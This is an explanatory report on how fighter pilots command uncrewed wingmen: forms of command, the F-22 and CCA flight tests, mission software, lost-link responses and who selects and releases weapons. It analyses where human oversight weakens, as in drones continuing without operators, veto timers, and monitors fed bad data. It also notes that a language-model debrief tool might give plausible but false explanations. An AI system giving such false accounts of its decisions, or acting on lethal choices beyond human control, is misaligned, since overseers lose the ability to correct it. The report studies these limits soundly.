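The scales do not specify what an operator enters. Most cockpit commands for a drone take one of five forms, and an interface may offer several.

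**Heading and speed.** The most direct way to steer a modern drone is to order a course, a speed and usually an altitude, which the autopilot holds until the next order. The operator doesn't have to move a control stick, but the crew must still notice a hill ahead and order a turn in time.

The operator places **waypoints** on a map. This is still steering, because the operator chooses the path, but it can be done minutes ahead, and the operator can then look away. Waypoints don't include the purpose of the flight. If the vehicle a drone was supposed to watch drives off, a drone with only waypoints will keep following its route and photograph the place the vehicle left.

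**Single behaviours.** The operator orders one continuing action, such as circling a point, following a truck or flying two kilometres to the right of the fighter. The software keeps recalculating the path, often relative to a moving object, so the operator knows what the drone is doing but not exactly where it will be in five minutes. In Boeing's demonstration, the E-2D crew could send the MQ-25 tanker a command of this kind to change the length of its orbit.

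**Tasks.** Researchers at the Bundeswehr University Munich developed *task-based guidance* for helicopter crews who direct several drones from the cockpit. The crew gives each drone a list of tasks, such as reconnoitring a route or an area. Software on board the drone interprets the list, checks it against the situation and adds any steps the crew left out. For example, if a drone is still on the ground when the crew orders it to reconnoitre a route, the software adds the take-off and the flight to the start of the route. The researchers wanted crews to be able to speak to a drone much as they would to a human subordinate, without spelling out every step.

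Commanding a drone by task works only if the software interprets "reconnoitre" as the crew intends. Like a human subordinate, a well-designed drone can request clarification of an ambiguous order, but each request uses some of the attention that assigning a task was supposed to save the crew.

**Plays.** Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman took the idea of plays from team sports, where a coach calls a named play and the players already know their parts. A play is a prepared routine of several tasks, possibly for several vehicles. An operator in a hurry can call it by name and leave the default settings, while one with more time can adjust it in detail, for instance by changing the route, forbidding an area, or assigning a particular drone to one part. In Hussein and Abbass's terms, this makes the system adaptable, because the human decides each time how much to delegate.

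Manufacturers use the word more loosely. Boeing's "playbook" for the MQ-25 included "turn here", which is only a steering command, so a claim that a pilot "calls plays" is weak evidence of how much the software does.

### One reconnaissance mission, five ways

Suppose a helicopter crew wants to know whether there are vehicles on a 20-kilometre stretch of road. Its drone is waiting 10 kilometres from the near end of the road and flies at 40 metres per second. The drone has to fly to the road, follow it, circle each vehicle once, and fly 18 kilometres back to where it started. There are two vehicles, and each circle takes two minutes. Flying to and from the road takes 700 seconds, following the road takes 500, and circling the vehicles takes 240, which adds up to 24 minutes.

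All these numbers, and the counts that follow, are illustrative. One input means one completed command, however many buttons the operator presses.

With heading and speed commands, the operator might need a new heading every 20 seconds along the road and around the vehicles, and every 100 seconds on the way there and back:

740 ÷ 20 + 700 ÷ 100 = 37 + 7 = 44 inputs

If the operator also has to move the camera every 20 seconds while there is something to look at, this adds another 37, for a total of 81.

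With waypoints, the operator places one at the near end of the road, ten more along it and one at the holding point. For each vehicle, the operator adds four waypoints for the circle and a command to resume the route. That makes 22 inputs for the aircraft, and the camera still needs 37.

With single behaviours, the operator orders the drone to go to the road, follow it, circle the first vehicle, follow the road again, circle the second, follow the road to its end, and return. The camera points at whatever the drone is following or circling.

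| Form of command | Inputs | What the operator still decides in flight | What is left to the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heading and speed | 81 (44 flight, 37 camera) | Every turn, where to look, what counts as a vehicle | Holding the ordered course, speed and altitude |
| Waypoints | 59 (22 flight, 37 camera) | The path, where to look, what counts as a vehicle | Turns and timing between waypoints |
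| Single behaviours | 7 | The order of actions, what counts as a vehicle | The exact path, pointing the camera |
| Tasks | 4 (search the road, inspect each of two vehicles, return) | Which of the reported objects to inspect | Also finding possible vehicles, resuming the search after each inspection |
| Play | 2 (call the routine for this road, exclude a village) | The road and any limits; whether to interrupt | Also deciding which objects deserve a closer look, and when to return |

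The number of inputs falls most, by 52, when the crew moves from setting waypoints to commanding single behaviours, and 37 of the inputs saved are for the camera. In this example, a camera that follows the road by itself saves the crew more work than any improvement to the autopilot would.

The number of inputs is a poor guide to how much the operator decides. Moving from tasks to a play saves only two inputs, but the software then chooses which vehicles to inspect, a choice the crew would otherwise make from a list of possible vehicles. If the software mistakes a camouflaged truck for a barn and the aircraft flies on, the crew may never know that there was something to look at.

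A play also moves some of the work to before the flight. Somebody had to write the routine, including the rule for what counts as a vehicle, and that person may have been a programmer who finished a year earlier. The crew can change only the settings that person left open.

The mission above favors the higher forms of command because it goes to plan. If a third vehicle turns off the road into a forest, an operator who is steering can turn to follow it, but one who has called a play must interrupt the play and then use a simpler command to follow the vehicle. This is a strong argument for an interface that offers several forms of command at once.

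Parasuraman, Miller and three colleagues tested such an interface in 2005, using a capture-the-flag computer game in which participants led up to eight simulated robots against another team. Participants performed better when they could use both plays and waypoints than when they had only one, though using both took slightly more work. In a further experiment, the flexible interfaces had an advantage with four robots but not with eight, presumably because extra ways to give a command help only when operators have time to choose between them.

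Hussein and Abbass report a similar trade-off from a simulation by Kolling and others, in which swarms had to forage. Simple robots acting autonomously did better than swarms whose low-level actions a human controlled, but the humans were better at adapting to unstructured surroundings, which are more like a battlefield. Both studies were games with simulated robots, though, and the participants weren't also flying an aircraft.

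### Choosing between plans in a fighter cockpit

Software that can plan may also respond to a surprise by proposing a new plan. In *Mission Management in Human Autonomy Teams*, Ernst, Thomas-Friedrich and Friedrich (2026) describe a cockpit interface for this, which they designed at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) with help from several fighter pilots. They expect managing the drones to become one of the pilot's main jobs and flying the fighter to take less of the pilot's time.

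In their example, eight drones are to attack an airfield when a surface-to-air missile system appears near the runway. The display shows the expected results of the current plan:

- It meets 60 percent of the mission's objectives.
- Its risk level is 80 percent.
- Its overall success rate is 40 percent, and the bar for this turns red.

The planning software then offers two plans, A and B. The pilot can see them side by side, with each drone's target on a map and each task's timing on a chart. The pilot chooses or adapts one, and the drones carry it out with little further direction.

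The choice of plan is at level 3 on the ten-level scale, because the computer narrows the options to a few. The pilot has less control than this suggests, because the software also gathers the information, works out what it means, writes the plans and flies them, so three of the four stages are highly automated. If the software fails to find a better plan, the display will not show it. The pilot could build that plan by adapting one of those displayed, although Ernst and colleagues concentrate on how to display plans and give few details of how a pilot would change one.

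The pilot also depends on how the software calculates its scores. Ernst and colleagues call the overall success rate the sum of its two parts but give no formula. Their numbers would fit a simple average of 60 percent for objectives and 20 percent for safety, where safety is 100 minus the risk. These are sample figures on a mock-up, so the real rule may well be different. Under a simple average, a plan that achieved every objective at the maximum risk would score 50 percent, which a pilot could misread as an even chance of success.

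The interface shows only the three most general levels of information to avoid filling the screen. Grey icons mean all is well, yellow ones mark moderate problems, and red ones mark serious problems. The pilot can click on an icon to see details such as a timeline of each drone's tasks. In earlier simulator studies, airline and drone pilots identified faults accurately with displays of this type. Ernst and colleagues have not yet evaluated the fighter version with fighter pilots but plan to do so next.

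### The F-22 flights

The US Air Force has chosen the F-22 as the first fighter to direct its CCAs. The F-22 has a single seat, so its pilot can't hand the drone over to a colleague as an Apache pilot can. Three demonstrations between October 2025 and October 2026 show how the Air Force and its contractors are approaching this problem, though they have disclosed more about the equipment than the commands.

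#### October 2025: a tablet

On 21 October 2025, an F-22 pilot used a tablet to command an MQ-20 Avenger, General Atomics' stand-in for a CCA, over the Nevada Test and Training Range. General Atomics paid for the flight, which Defense One's *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight* (2025) describes as a first for the CCA effort.

TWZ's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission* reports that both aircraft carried a software-defined radio from L3Harris, whose functions engineers can change by loading new software. In the F-22, the tablet worked with a computer module called GRACE, which lets engineers add programs to the fighter more easily.

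It is much less clear what the pilot told the drone to do. General Atomics' spokesman said that the pilot "commanded the autonomous Avenger" for a "hypothetical mission", and Lockheed Martin (2025), which builds the F-22, said that the pilot sent it "control directions", which could be headings, waypoints or tasks. Neither company listed the commands or specified which decisions the MQ-20 made by itself. The flight showed that a pilot could send commands to the drone from an F-22 cockpit, but outsiders can learn little from it about how the two divided the work.

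Both companies had doubts about the tablet before the flight. Michael Atwood of General Atomics had tried one in a jet and said on a podcast that "it was really hard to fly the airplane", let alone operate its weapons and think about a second aircraft. John Clark, then head of Lockheed Martin's Skunk Works development division, said a touch screen was perhaps the fastest way to begin experiments but not necessarily the final design. The objection is mostly to the hardware, because a pilot has to look down and take a hand off the controls to use a tablet, even if the command is a single tap.

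#### February 2026: waypoints and tasks

General Atomics' *GA-ASI and USAF Demonstrate Manned-Unmanned Teaming With F-22 and MQ-20* (2026), the most informative account, describes a flight at Edwards Air Force Base in California that the company announced on 23 February. The pilot used Autonodyne's Bashi interface to send commands over a tactical data link. The commands included tactical manoeuvres, waypoint changes, combat air patrol (flying a holding pattern to guard an area) and engaging an airborne threat.

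So the pilot could give at least two kinds of command. Changing a waypoint steers the MQ-20, while ordering a combat air patrol gives it a task, and its software has to fly the pattern and watch for other aircraft. General Atomics' president, David Alexander, also said that the drone could use its own sensors "to make independent decisions". He didn't specify which decisions, so it's unclear whether the software in the engagement chose only the flight path towards a threat that the pilot had picked, or picked the threat as well.

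Press accounts disagree about the interface. Air Force Times places Bashi aboard the MQ-20, which would be an odd place for a pilot interface. SlashGear's *Unmanned Fighter Plays Wingman For F-22 Raptor Pilots* reports that the new arrangement replaced the tablet and gave the pilot smoother control. General Atomics confirmed neither point. Bashi is software and could have run on a tablet, one of the F-22's built-in displays or something else. The February flight is therefore not evidence that anyone has solved the problem Atwood described.

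#### October 2026: a CCA prototype

The prototypes themselves took longer to reach this stage. Air Force Times reports that a YFQ-42A had flown its first semi-autonomous mission by February 2026, carrying out commands for more than four hours, but the operator was on the ground. *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that crewed fighters flew alongside both CCA types in the summer without controlling them. Anduril said at the time that it had already tested the control arrangement in simulations and on the aircraft.

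On 16 October 2026, the Air Force announced the first flight in which a fighter pilot controlled the drone. According to its release, which D'Urso quotes, the F-22 pilot acted as an "airborne 'quarterback,' issuing high-level tactical directives to a single YFQ-44A". Stassis (2026) adds in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* that the drone's software interpreted the directives and carried them out in real time, performing manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks.

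This description fits tasking better than steering. Airforce Technology interprets it the same way, writing that the pilot gave broad instructions and did not control each movement. The word "quarterback" is weak evidence for tasking. A quarterback in American football often calls a play by name, which would match Miller and Parasuraman's idea, but Boeing also uses the word for the Apache, whose crew can steer a drone directly.

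The Air Force did not disclose which manoeuvres or combat tasks the drone performed. The Vanguard USA notes that the Air Force also left out the date, the place and the supplier of the software. Without a list of the directives, outsiders can't tell how many the pilot sent or whether the software ever had to wait for approval. The flight involved only one drone, whereas the Air Force planned for two per fighter.

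#### Emerald Flag

The next test of these commands is Emerald Flag, an exercise in Florida that brings many aircraft together in one larger operation. Trevithick and Altman (2026) report in *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* that the Air Force confirmed on 3 December 2026 that its CCAs had left Nevada for the exercise. Flight trackers followed two YFQ-42As and two YFQ-44As to Tyndall Air Force Base. The Air Force had published no results by then.

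Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett, director of operations in the unit working out how to use the CCAs, said in September that the drones would join older and newer fighters in a small attack on enemy air power. He hoped this would help pilots trust the drones. He also wanted answers to basic technical questions, such as "Does the button I push to say 'target' work properly?" Bartlett did not explain what the drone is supposed to do when a pilot pushes the button. It could start to track the marked aircraft, fly towards it, or prepare to shoot it down.

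## What the uncrewed vehicle's software decides for itself

An operator who orders a drone to patrol an area specifies the area and perhaps a height and an end time. The drone's onboard software decides the rest, which is most of what the aircraft needs to carry out the order. The MQ-20's software had to do this in February 2026, when an F-22 pilot ordered a combat air patrol. Some of these decisions are trivial, but others are tactical choices that the pilot might have made differently.

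### From "patrol this area" to a turn

Suppose a fighter pilot marks a box 60 kilometres long and 20 wide on a map and orders a drone to patrol it. The drone flies at 200 metres per second, and its radar scans only forward. All numbers in this example are invented.

The software starts with sensor data. Satellite navigation and motion sensors give the drone's position and attitude (which way it is tilted), probes measure its airspeed, and the radar and the data link supply reports of other aircraft. The software then has to combine these into one picture. Say the drone's radar detects an aircraft, and the fighter's radar reports one 800 metres away from that spot. If the typical errors of the two radars are 500 and 700 metres, two reports of the same aircraft would typically differ by about

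√(500² + 700²) ≈ 860 metres

A gap of 800 metres between two reports is unremarkable, so the software will probably merge them into one aircraft. If it does this when two aircraft are flying close together, the pilot's display will show only one.

Next comes the plan. A common patrol pattern is a racetrack, with two straight legs joined by half-turns. The radius of a level turn is

r = v² ÷ (g × √(n² − 1))

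where v is the speed, g is the acceleration of gravity and n is the lift as a multiple of the aircraft's weight. At n = 2, the radius is about 2.4 kilometres and a half-turn takes 37 seconds. With legs of 40 kilometres, a lap takes just under eight minutes. If the software points the legs towards the direction an enemy would probably come from, the radar faces away from that direction for almost four minutes of every lap. A second drone on the other side of the racetrack could cover the gap. But the pilot who ordered "patrol" did not choose the gap and may not know about it.

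The software flies the turn by moving the control surfaces, correcting them many times a second. Meanwhile, it checks the drone's height, its fuel, and its distance from other aircraft and the edges of the box. If the flight home takes 250 kilograms of fuel and the reserve is 150, the drone leaves when it has 400 kilograms left. It does so even if the pilot needs it then, unless the designers provided an override.

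*From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar breakdown from OFFSET, a DARPA programme on swarms. The operator turns the mission into tactics, which are made up of simple actions called primitives, and the primitives use algorithms. Here, the patrol would be a tactic, "fly to this point" a primitive, and the path calculation an algorithm. An operator can know which tactic a drone is carrying out without knowing which algorithm it uses.

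### Flight autonomy and mission autonomy

The US Air Force divides the uncrewed aircraft's software into flight autonomy and mission autonomy. Flight autonomy keeps the aircraft flying safely along a commanded path. Colonel Timothy Helfrich describes it in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA’s AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight* as "just the basic things that make sure that the aircraft flies and it's safe". Mission autonomy handles the tactics. On a patrol, it chooses the racetrack pattern and decides whether to investigate a strange aircraft, while flight autonomy holds the turn and prevents a stall. Even the operator's take-off order goes to mission autonomy, which then commands the flight software.

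According to the U.S. Air Force's briefing slides *Air Dominance Architectures* (2025), the aircraft's manufacturer builds the flight autonomy and another supplier can build the mission autonomy. The interface between them follows a government-owned standard, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA). The Air Force published it in July 2026 and calls the resulting way of buying software "Mission Autonomy Sold Separately" (Smith, 2026, *Air Force Publishes Open Architecture Standards for Mission Systems, Autonomy*).

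The Air Force wants to keep the flight software separate from the mission software partly so that it doesn't depend on one supplier. The separation also makes updates easier. A mistake in the flight software can destroy the aircraft, so every change to it needs careful testing. If a new patrol tactic doesn't change the flight software, the Air Force can skip much of that testing.

Collins Aerospace's Sidekick software flew the YFQ-42A on its four-hour flight in early February 2026, the first by a CCA prototype with mission autonomy from an outside supplier. General Atomics' *GA-ASI Achieves New Milestone With Semi-Autonomous CCA Flight* (2026) says the team switched on the autonomy mode from the ground station, and the aircraft carried out "various commands" from the ground operator "with high accuracy". The flight is good evidence that Collins's software could control General Atomics' aircraft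 through the standard interface. But the company does not list the commands, which could have been heading changes or patrols, so it is hard to tell how much Sidekick decided.

On 24 February, Anduril's YFQ-44A switched mission software in flight. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight* reports that the aircraft took off and flew to a set point, where Shield AI's Hivemind took over and completed a series of tests. Anduril's Lattice software then repeated them before the aircraft landed. Open Arsenal's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)*, the official web page for the standard, lists a similar flight by Northrop Grumman's Talon IQ. Hivemind flew a combat air patrol and engaged a target, and the aircraft then switched back to Northrop's software.

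Some claims about A-GRA go beyond what flight tests have demonstrated. Open Arsenal says both Sidekick and Hivemind have flown both CCA prototypes. But Ben Bradley of Shield AI told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the Air Force had paired Hivemind with Anduril's aircraft for flight tests, and that Hivemind flew General Atomics' CCA in simulation. Hivemind had also flown an actual MQ-20, an older aircraft. Bradley said adapting Hivemind to a new aircraft takes weeks, whereas Open Arsenal advertises swaps "in hours rather than months". They could both be right if the hours refer to software that engineers have already adapted.

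Interchangeable software could make an aircraft's response to an order harder for the pilot to predict. The Air Force's slides list a "common user experience" among the benefits of A-GRA, so the pilot might press the same "patrol" button whichever software is on board, but Sidekick and Hivemind might fly different racetracks or react to a strange aircraft at different distances. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, who commands the unit that experiments with CCAs, said that the programs are neither the same nor equally good. An update could also change what a familiar order does, which would require pilots to retrain and make outside inspection harder.

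### The autopilot fault of April 2026

A YFQ-42A crashed after take-off on 6 April 2026. The aircraft was a total loss, but nobody was hurt. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to "an autopilot miscalculation for the weight and center of gravity", which the company fixed in software after a joint review with the Air Force.

Trimble (2026), in *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*, adds that the autopilot was new. General Atomics' standard autopilot had flown nearly 700,000 sorties, but on drones that do not manoeuvre hard. The fighter version had flown about 43 times when the company's president, David Alexander, spoke in June. It has to limit every command so that a sharp turn doesn't overstress the aircraft, and the limits change with speed.

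Trimble calls it a non-linear inversion autopilot. An autopilot of this kind contains a mathematical model of the aircraft and works backwards from the motion it wants to the control movement that should produce it. For the nose moving up or down, a simplified version is

δ = (I × α − M) ÷ B

Here δ is the movement of the control surface, α is the angular acceleration the autopilot commands, I is the aircraft's resistance to rotating, M is the turning force already acting on it, and B is the extra turning force from each degree of control movement. Suppose I × α is 20 units, M is 5 and B is 3. The autopilot then moves the surface by 5 degrees. If the centre of gravity differs from its position in the model, and M is really 11, the same 5 degrees produces a total of 26 units, 30 percent more than commanded. The autopilot can use motion sensors to correct such errors, but just after take-off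 there is little height or time to do so. These numbers only illustrate why the centre of gravity matters. General Atomics has not published the size or direction of its error.

The fault was in the flight autonomy, and the published finding does not attribute the crash to any mission software. This is compatible with the case for separating the two, but it weakens the claim, often made alongside it, that suppliers can update their software without worrying about the aircraft's safety. Air & Space Forces Magazine had made that claim shortly before the crash, reasoning that the flight software was "already settled", but the flight software on such a new aircraft was not yet settled.

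### Rules, planners and learned policies

How well a pilot can predict what a drone will do depends a lot on the method its mission software uses to select actions. There are three main methods, and one drone can use all of them for different functions.

Hand-written rules are the easiest to predict. A rule might be "if an unidentified aircraft comes within 40 kilometres, turn towards it and report". A pilot can learn this before the flight and know what the drone will do. But the rules only cover situations the programmer thought of. If two unidentified aircraft arrive from opposite directions, this rule doesn't specify which one the drone should turn towards.

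A planner compares possible actions and picks the one with the best score. Suppose it scores a route by adding its length in minutes to 100 times the estimated risk of losing the drone, and prefers the lowest total:

- The northern route takes 10 minutes with a risk of 0.10, so it scores 10 + 10 = 20.
- The southern route takes 14 minutes with a risk of 0.05, so it scores 14 + 5 = 19.

The drone goes south. If a new radar report lowers the northern risk to 0.08, the northern score falls to 18 and the drone goes north instead. The planner has worked as designed, but a pilot who didn't see the report would be surprised. Pilots can predict a planner fairly well if they know the scoring rule and see the same data, but keeping track of both is hard while flying a fighter.

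A learned policy is a function, usually a neural network, that converts sensor readings into actions. Training adjusts it over many simulated flights until it scores well. Nobody writes a rule for each situation, so the pilot has no rules to study and must rely on experience of how the policy behaved before, which is of limited help in a new situation. Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, give the example of a vision system that was trained on summer images and may behave differently once the leaves change colour. They also warn that a model can be confidently wrong in conditions missing from its training, so its confidence is a poor safety check.

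The best-known test of learned policies in a real fighter used the X-62A, a modified F-16 that first flew with AI packages in December 2022. In September 2023, it flew simulated dogfights against a crewed F-16. DARPA said the following April that the safety pilots on board never had to switch the AI off during the dogfights. *Up to Speed* (Strauss, 2024) describes these pilots as part of the oversight that officials promised. DARPA also said the team had changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights. That fits what Heather Penney, a former F-16 pilot, told Air & Space Forces Magazine, which is that humidity, wind and other differences in the air make moving from simulation to real flight very difficult.

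The tests therefore support the claim that a learned policy can fly a fighter aggressively with a person ready to take over. They are weaker evidence that one could fly a CCA, which has nobody on board to take over. It is also unclear how far the tests apply to Sidekick and Hivemind, because press reports call both "AI pilots", a label that could cover any mixture of rules, planning and learning.

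Run-time assurance is one way to use a learned policy without trusting it completely. Engineers pair the policy with a simpler, verified program and a monitor that switches to that program when the aircraft gets close to a safety limit. If the minimum height is 1,500 metres and the aircraft loses 400 metres pulling out of a dive, the monitor must take over at 1,900 metres or higher, even if the policy was about to pull up by itself. Pilots can then predict that the drone will break off at about that height, even though they may not be able to predict how it will fight.

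Even this protection depends on good data. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *System Malfunctions Led to Reaper Crash* describes a 2013 accident in which an MQ-9's satellite and inertial navigation failed, its autopilot received invalid attitude data, and the aircraft became uncontrollable. A monitor that used the same data would have had the same problem. Limits are also much easier to write for height than for tactics, since no simple number defines "don't leave the other aircraft exposed". *Beyond Human Error*, a project note from the Naval Postgraduate School research group CRUSER, calls assessing the safety of autonomous systems "an open basic research problem".

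The Air Force also hopes that pilots will learn to predict the software by discussing flights afterwards. Jensen wants to ask a large language model what the mission software did at a given moment and why. Lincoln Laboratory's *Human-AI mission debrief enters Air Force through ARCADE* describes a tool that his unit is adding to its debriefings. Such a tool could save much searching through flight data. But a language model can also give a plausible reason unrelated to the real decision, so someone would need to check its answers against the record of what the software computed.

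### How a drone detects and handles a lost link

In the cases so far, the operator could still see the drone and send it a new order. When the link is lost, the aircraft must rely on whatever people gave it beforehand. The details vary by aircraft, but the sequence is usually roughly as follows.

1. **Detection.** The control station sends short messages at regular intervals, even when the operator orders nothing. Each valid message restarts a timer on the drone. If the timer reaches its limit, say 30 seconds, the software declares the link lost.
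2. **Waiting.** Many interruptions are short, for instance when a banked wing blocks the antenna. The drone may hold its course, circle or climb to regain the signal while a second timer runs.
3. **Preset response.** If the second timer also runs out, the drone returns, loiters at a chosen point or continues its task.
4. **Recovery or landing.** If the link comes back, the operator can take over again. If it doesn't, the drone lands by itself or flies to a place where another crew can reach it by a direct link. One that can do neither eventually runs out of fuel.

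If the drone loses its link to the remote pilot, it can also alert air traffic controllers. Its transponder broadcasts a four-digit code to them, and it can set that code to 7400, which means the link is lost.

The length of the first timer is a compromise. With a 30-second limit, a drone flying at 200 metres per second could travel six kilometres while following an order that the pilot may already be trying to cancel. With a two-second limit, it might abandon its patrol every time a turn interrupted the link. The link can also fail in only one direction. If only the commands fail, the pilot may not notice until the drone doesn't follow an order. If only the video and status reports fail, the drone keeps receiving valid messages, so its timer never runs out even though the pilot can't see what it is doing.

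The designers decide which responses are possible, often years before the flight. Mission planners usually pick a response, a route and a loiter point before take-off, within the unit's operating procedures and any rules for the airspace. On some drones the crew can update the plan during the flight, but only while the link works. The next generation of software may make more of these decisions itself. Flying's *Air Force Taps Merlin to Refine Aircraft Autonomy* reports that Merlin Labs is contributing a part of A-GRA that detects faults, recovers from failures and adapts the mission.

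### CODE, and drones that continue without the operator

DARPA tested the "continue" response in its Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE) programme, using software developed by Raytheon. In trials at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona, which the agency described in November 2018, up to six real drones flew with up to 24 simulated ones against simulated air defences. At first, a mission commander supervised the group. The testers then cut off communications and, for long periods, satellite navigation. According to DARPA, the drones kept to the intent of the mission plan and pursued its objectives "without live human direction". They shared out the work among themselves and reacted to threats that appeared on the way.

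CODE was an impressive demonstration that drones can continue a mission after losing their communications link. But the account comes from the agency that funded CODE, and the drones faced simulated defences on a test range. An unexpected civilian aircraft or a friendly unit in the wrong place would be a harder test of whether software can follow a commander's intent.

When the link went down, the commander went from "on the loop" to "out of the loop" and could no longer supervise the vehicle or intervene. The only human control left was the plan, limits and permissions that people had loaded earlier.

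### How settings decide what is left of the operator's role

Suppose the link fails at minute 20 of the patrol from the beginning of the section and comes back at minute 40. The first timer runs for 30 seconds and the second then runs for two minutes, so the preset response begins at minute 22.5.

| Preset response | What the drone does until minute 40 | What the software decides meanwhile | What the pilot gets back |
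|---|---|---|---|
| Return | Flies up to 210 kilometres towards base | How to follow the route home and avoid other aircraft | A distant drone, or one that has landed; nobody has watched the area |
| Loiter | Circles at a chosen point | How to stay there safely | A drone nearby and ready for orders |
| Continue, but only observe | Keeps patrolling and records what it sees | Also where to look and what to record | A drone on patrol, with a record of 17.5 minutes that the pilot missed |
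| Continue and respond | Patrols and reacts to other aircraft | Also which aircraft to approach, and how | A situation that the software has helped to create |

The last two rows are the only cases in which the software makes tactical decisions while the pilot is out of contact. The pilot loses contact just as completely in the other two, but the software has much less to decide.

Approval and veto settings matter just as much. A lost link blocks any action that needs the pilot's consent. If the pilot has only a timed veto, losing the link removes the veto, but the countdown to the action may keep running. Designers can prevent this by having the software stop the countdown when the link fails. A pilot who has never lost the link in training might not know whether the software does this.

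A good military argument against always choosing "return" is that an enemy who learns of the setting could make the drone leave the patrol area by jamming the link for two and a half minutes. Loitering is not much better if the loiter point is far from the patrol. With "continue", the enemy gains less from jamming, but the pilot can no longer call the drone off after learning that an aircraft in the area is friendly.

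A sensible compromise is to let the drone continue within narrower limits, for example by observing for 15 minutes and then returning home, so that the operator's earlier decision applies only for a limited time. This offers less protection when the situation changes quickly, and 15 minutes is a long time in air combat.

### Accidents involving a lost link

Lost link is an old problem for ordinary remotely piloted drones. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lost Satellite Link Leads to Predator Disappearance in CENTCOM* describes an MQ-1B Predator that disappeared on a combat mission in September 2017 after its satellite link failed. The crew could not restore contact, and investigators lacked the evidence to determine why the link failed.

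A preset response is also of little use if the aircraft has no room to carry it out. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports another accident in which an MQ-9 pilot told a crew member to cut the connection to the ground antenna as the drone left the runway. The drone rose no higher than 18 feet before it hit the ground, causing about $16.1 million in damage. Investigators blamed the decision to cut the link, so this was more a human error than an equipment failure.

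The most prominent recent case is still unexplained. On 9 April 2026, a US Navy MQ-4C Triton over the Persian Gulf broadcast the lost-link code 7400 and descended from 52,000 to 9,500 feet in just under 15 minutes, according to The Aviationist's *MQ-4 Triton Disappears over Persian Gulf after Squawking Comms Link Loss* (2026). It reportedly switched to 7700, the general emergency code, before its signal vanished. The Navy later confirmed the crash, but Breaking Defense's *Navy MQ-4C Triton suffers Class A mishap* reported that it was unclear whether enemy fire or a mechanical problem had caused it. Either could also have broken the link, so the code alone does not show that a lost link caused the crash.

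Other recent losses involved neither software nor the link. U.S. Air Force investigators found that an MQ-9A crashed on 31 August 2025 because a chafed wire in the fuel control unit had starved the engine of fuel. Published findings on these 2025 and 2026 accidents attribute only the YFQ-42A crash to software and none to the link. Investigators may still reach a different conclusion about the Triton.

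## Who selects the target and who releases the weapon

Militaries call the steps of an attack a kill chain, and either a person or software can carry out each step. A crew can leave a drone's route, turns and radar to the software and still make every decision about its missiles, or steer the drone by hand and let the software choose the targets.

| Step | What a person may do | What the software may do |
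|---|---|---|
| Detect | Watch the radar picture and notice a new aircraft | Search a sector and report every contact |
| Identify | Compare the contact with flight plans, radio calls and other sensors | Match its speed and radar signature to a stored type and label it |
| Select | Pick the aircraft to attack | Rank the contacts, then propose one or pick one |
| Authorise | Give permission, sometimes after asking a commander | Check the target against conditions that a person set earlier |
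| Release | Press the button that launches the missile | Wait for a good firing position and launch |
| Assess | Study the radar or video and decide whether to fire again | Report a hit or a miss, and propose or begin a second attack |

Selecting a target and authorising an attack on it are separate decisions that are easily confused. A pilot can select an aircraft without having permission to attack it, because the rules of engagement (the orders on when forces may use weapons) reserve that decision for a commander. A commander can also authorise attacks on "any enemy bomber" without selecting a particular one.

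Public statements are mostly about release, which may be the least important of these three steps. A pilot who picks the target and lets the software time the launch decides more than one who fires at a target the software picked.

Even then, the missile partly determines which aircraft it hits. An AIM-120, the air-to-air missile in the tests below, switches on its own radar near the end of its flight. If another aircraft is close to the target at that moment, the missile may home in on the wrong one, and the pilot can do little to stop it.

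### Four arrangements, one engagement

A team can divide selection, authorisation and release in many ways, but four arrangements cover most of them.

- **Direct selection:** the operator picks the target and fires.
- **Approval:** the software proposes a target and holds its fire until the operator consents.
- **Veto:** the software announces an attack and carries it out unless the operator stops it.
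- **Advance authorisation:** the operator permits attacks on any target of a given kind within a stated area and time. The software looks for targets that fit and attacks them.

Suppose a fighter pilot has one uncrewed wingman, whose radar detects two aircraft 100 kilometres ahead. The southern one is an enemy fighter. The northern one is a friendly fighter flying home, but its radio that answers identification requests has failed. Since neither aircraft answers, the software labels both hostile. All numbers in this example are invented.

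The wingman and the two aircraft approach each other at a combined 500 metres per second, and the wingman has to be within 50 kilometres to launch. It gets there after

(100 − 50) km ÷ 0.5 km/s = 100 seconds

At second 90, the crew of a radar aircraft radios that the northern aircraft is friendly. Nobody can call back a missile after launch.

With direct selection, the pilot studies both aircraft and gives the launch order at second 100. By then the pilot has heard the report and, if they match it to the right symbol on the display, can attack only the southern aircraft.

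If the pilot's approval is required, the software proposes both targets at second 40, the pilot consents at second 50, and the software launches at second 100. At the time of consent, the pilot knows only the position, speed and label of each aircraft. The report arrives at second 90, 40 seconds after the pilot consented, so it helps only if the interface has a cancel command and the pilot uses it within the ten seconds before launch.

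In veto mode, the software announces both attacks at second 40 and launches at second 100. An attentive pilot again has ten seconds to react to the report. A pilot busy evading a missile makes no decision about either aircraft, and that pilot's last decision was to switch on the veto mode, say 20 minutes before the launch.

With advance authorisation, the pilot permits the software to attack any hostile fighter in a box 60 kilometres long and 20 wide for the next half hour. The flight plans show no friendly aircraft there. Fifteen minutes later, the radar detects two aircraft, and the software attacks both without contacting the pilot.

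| Arrangement | Last human decision | Time before launch | What the pilot knew then | The friendly aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct selection | The launch order | None | Both tracks and labels, and the radio report | Survives if the pilot matches the report to the right track |
| Approval | Consent to the proposal | 50 seconds | Both tracks and labels | Comes under attack unless the pilot cancels in time |
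| Veto, attentive pilot | Whether to let the countdown run | Up to the last moment | Both tracks and labels, and the radio report | Survives if the pilot vetoes in time |
| Veto, busy pilot | Switching on the veto mode | 20 minutes | Nothing about these two aircraft | Comes under attack |
| Advance authorisation | Setting the limits | Almost 17 minutes | Flight plans and intelligence | Comes under attack |

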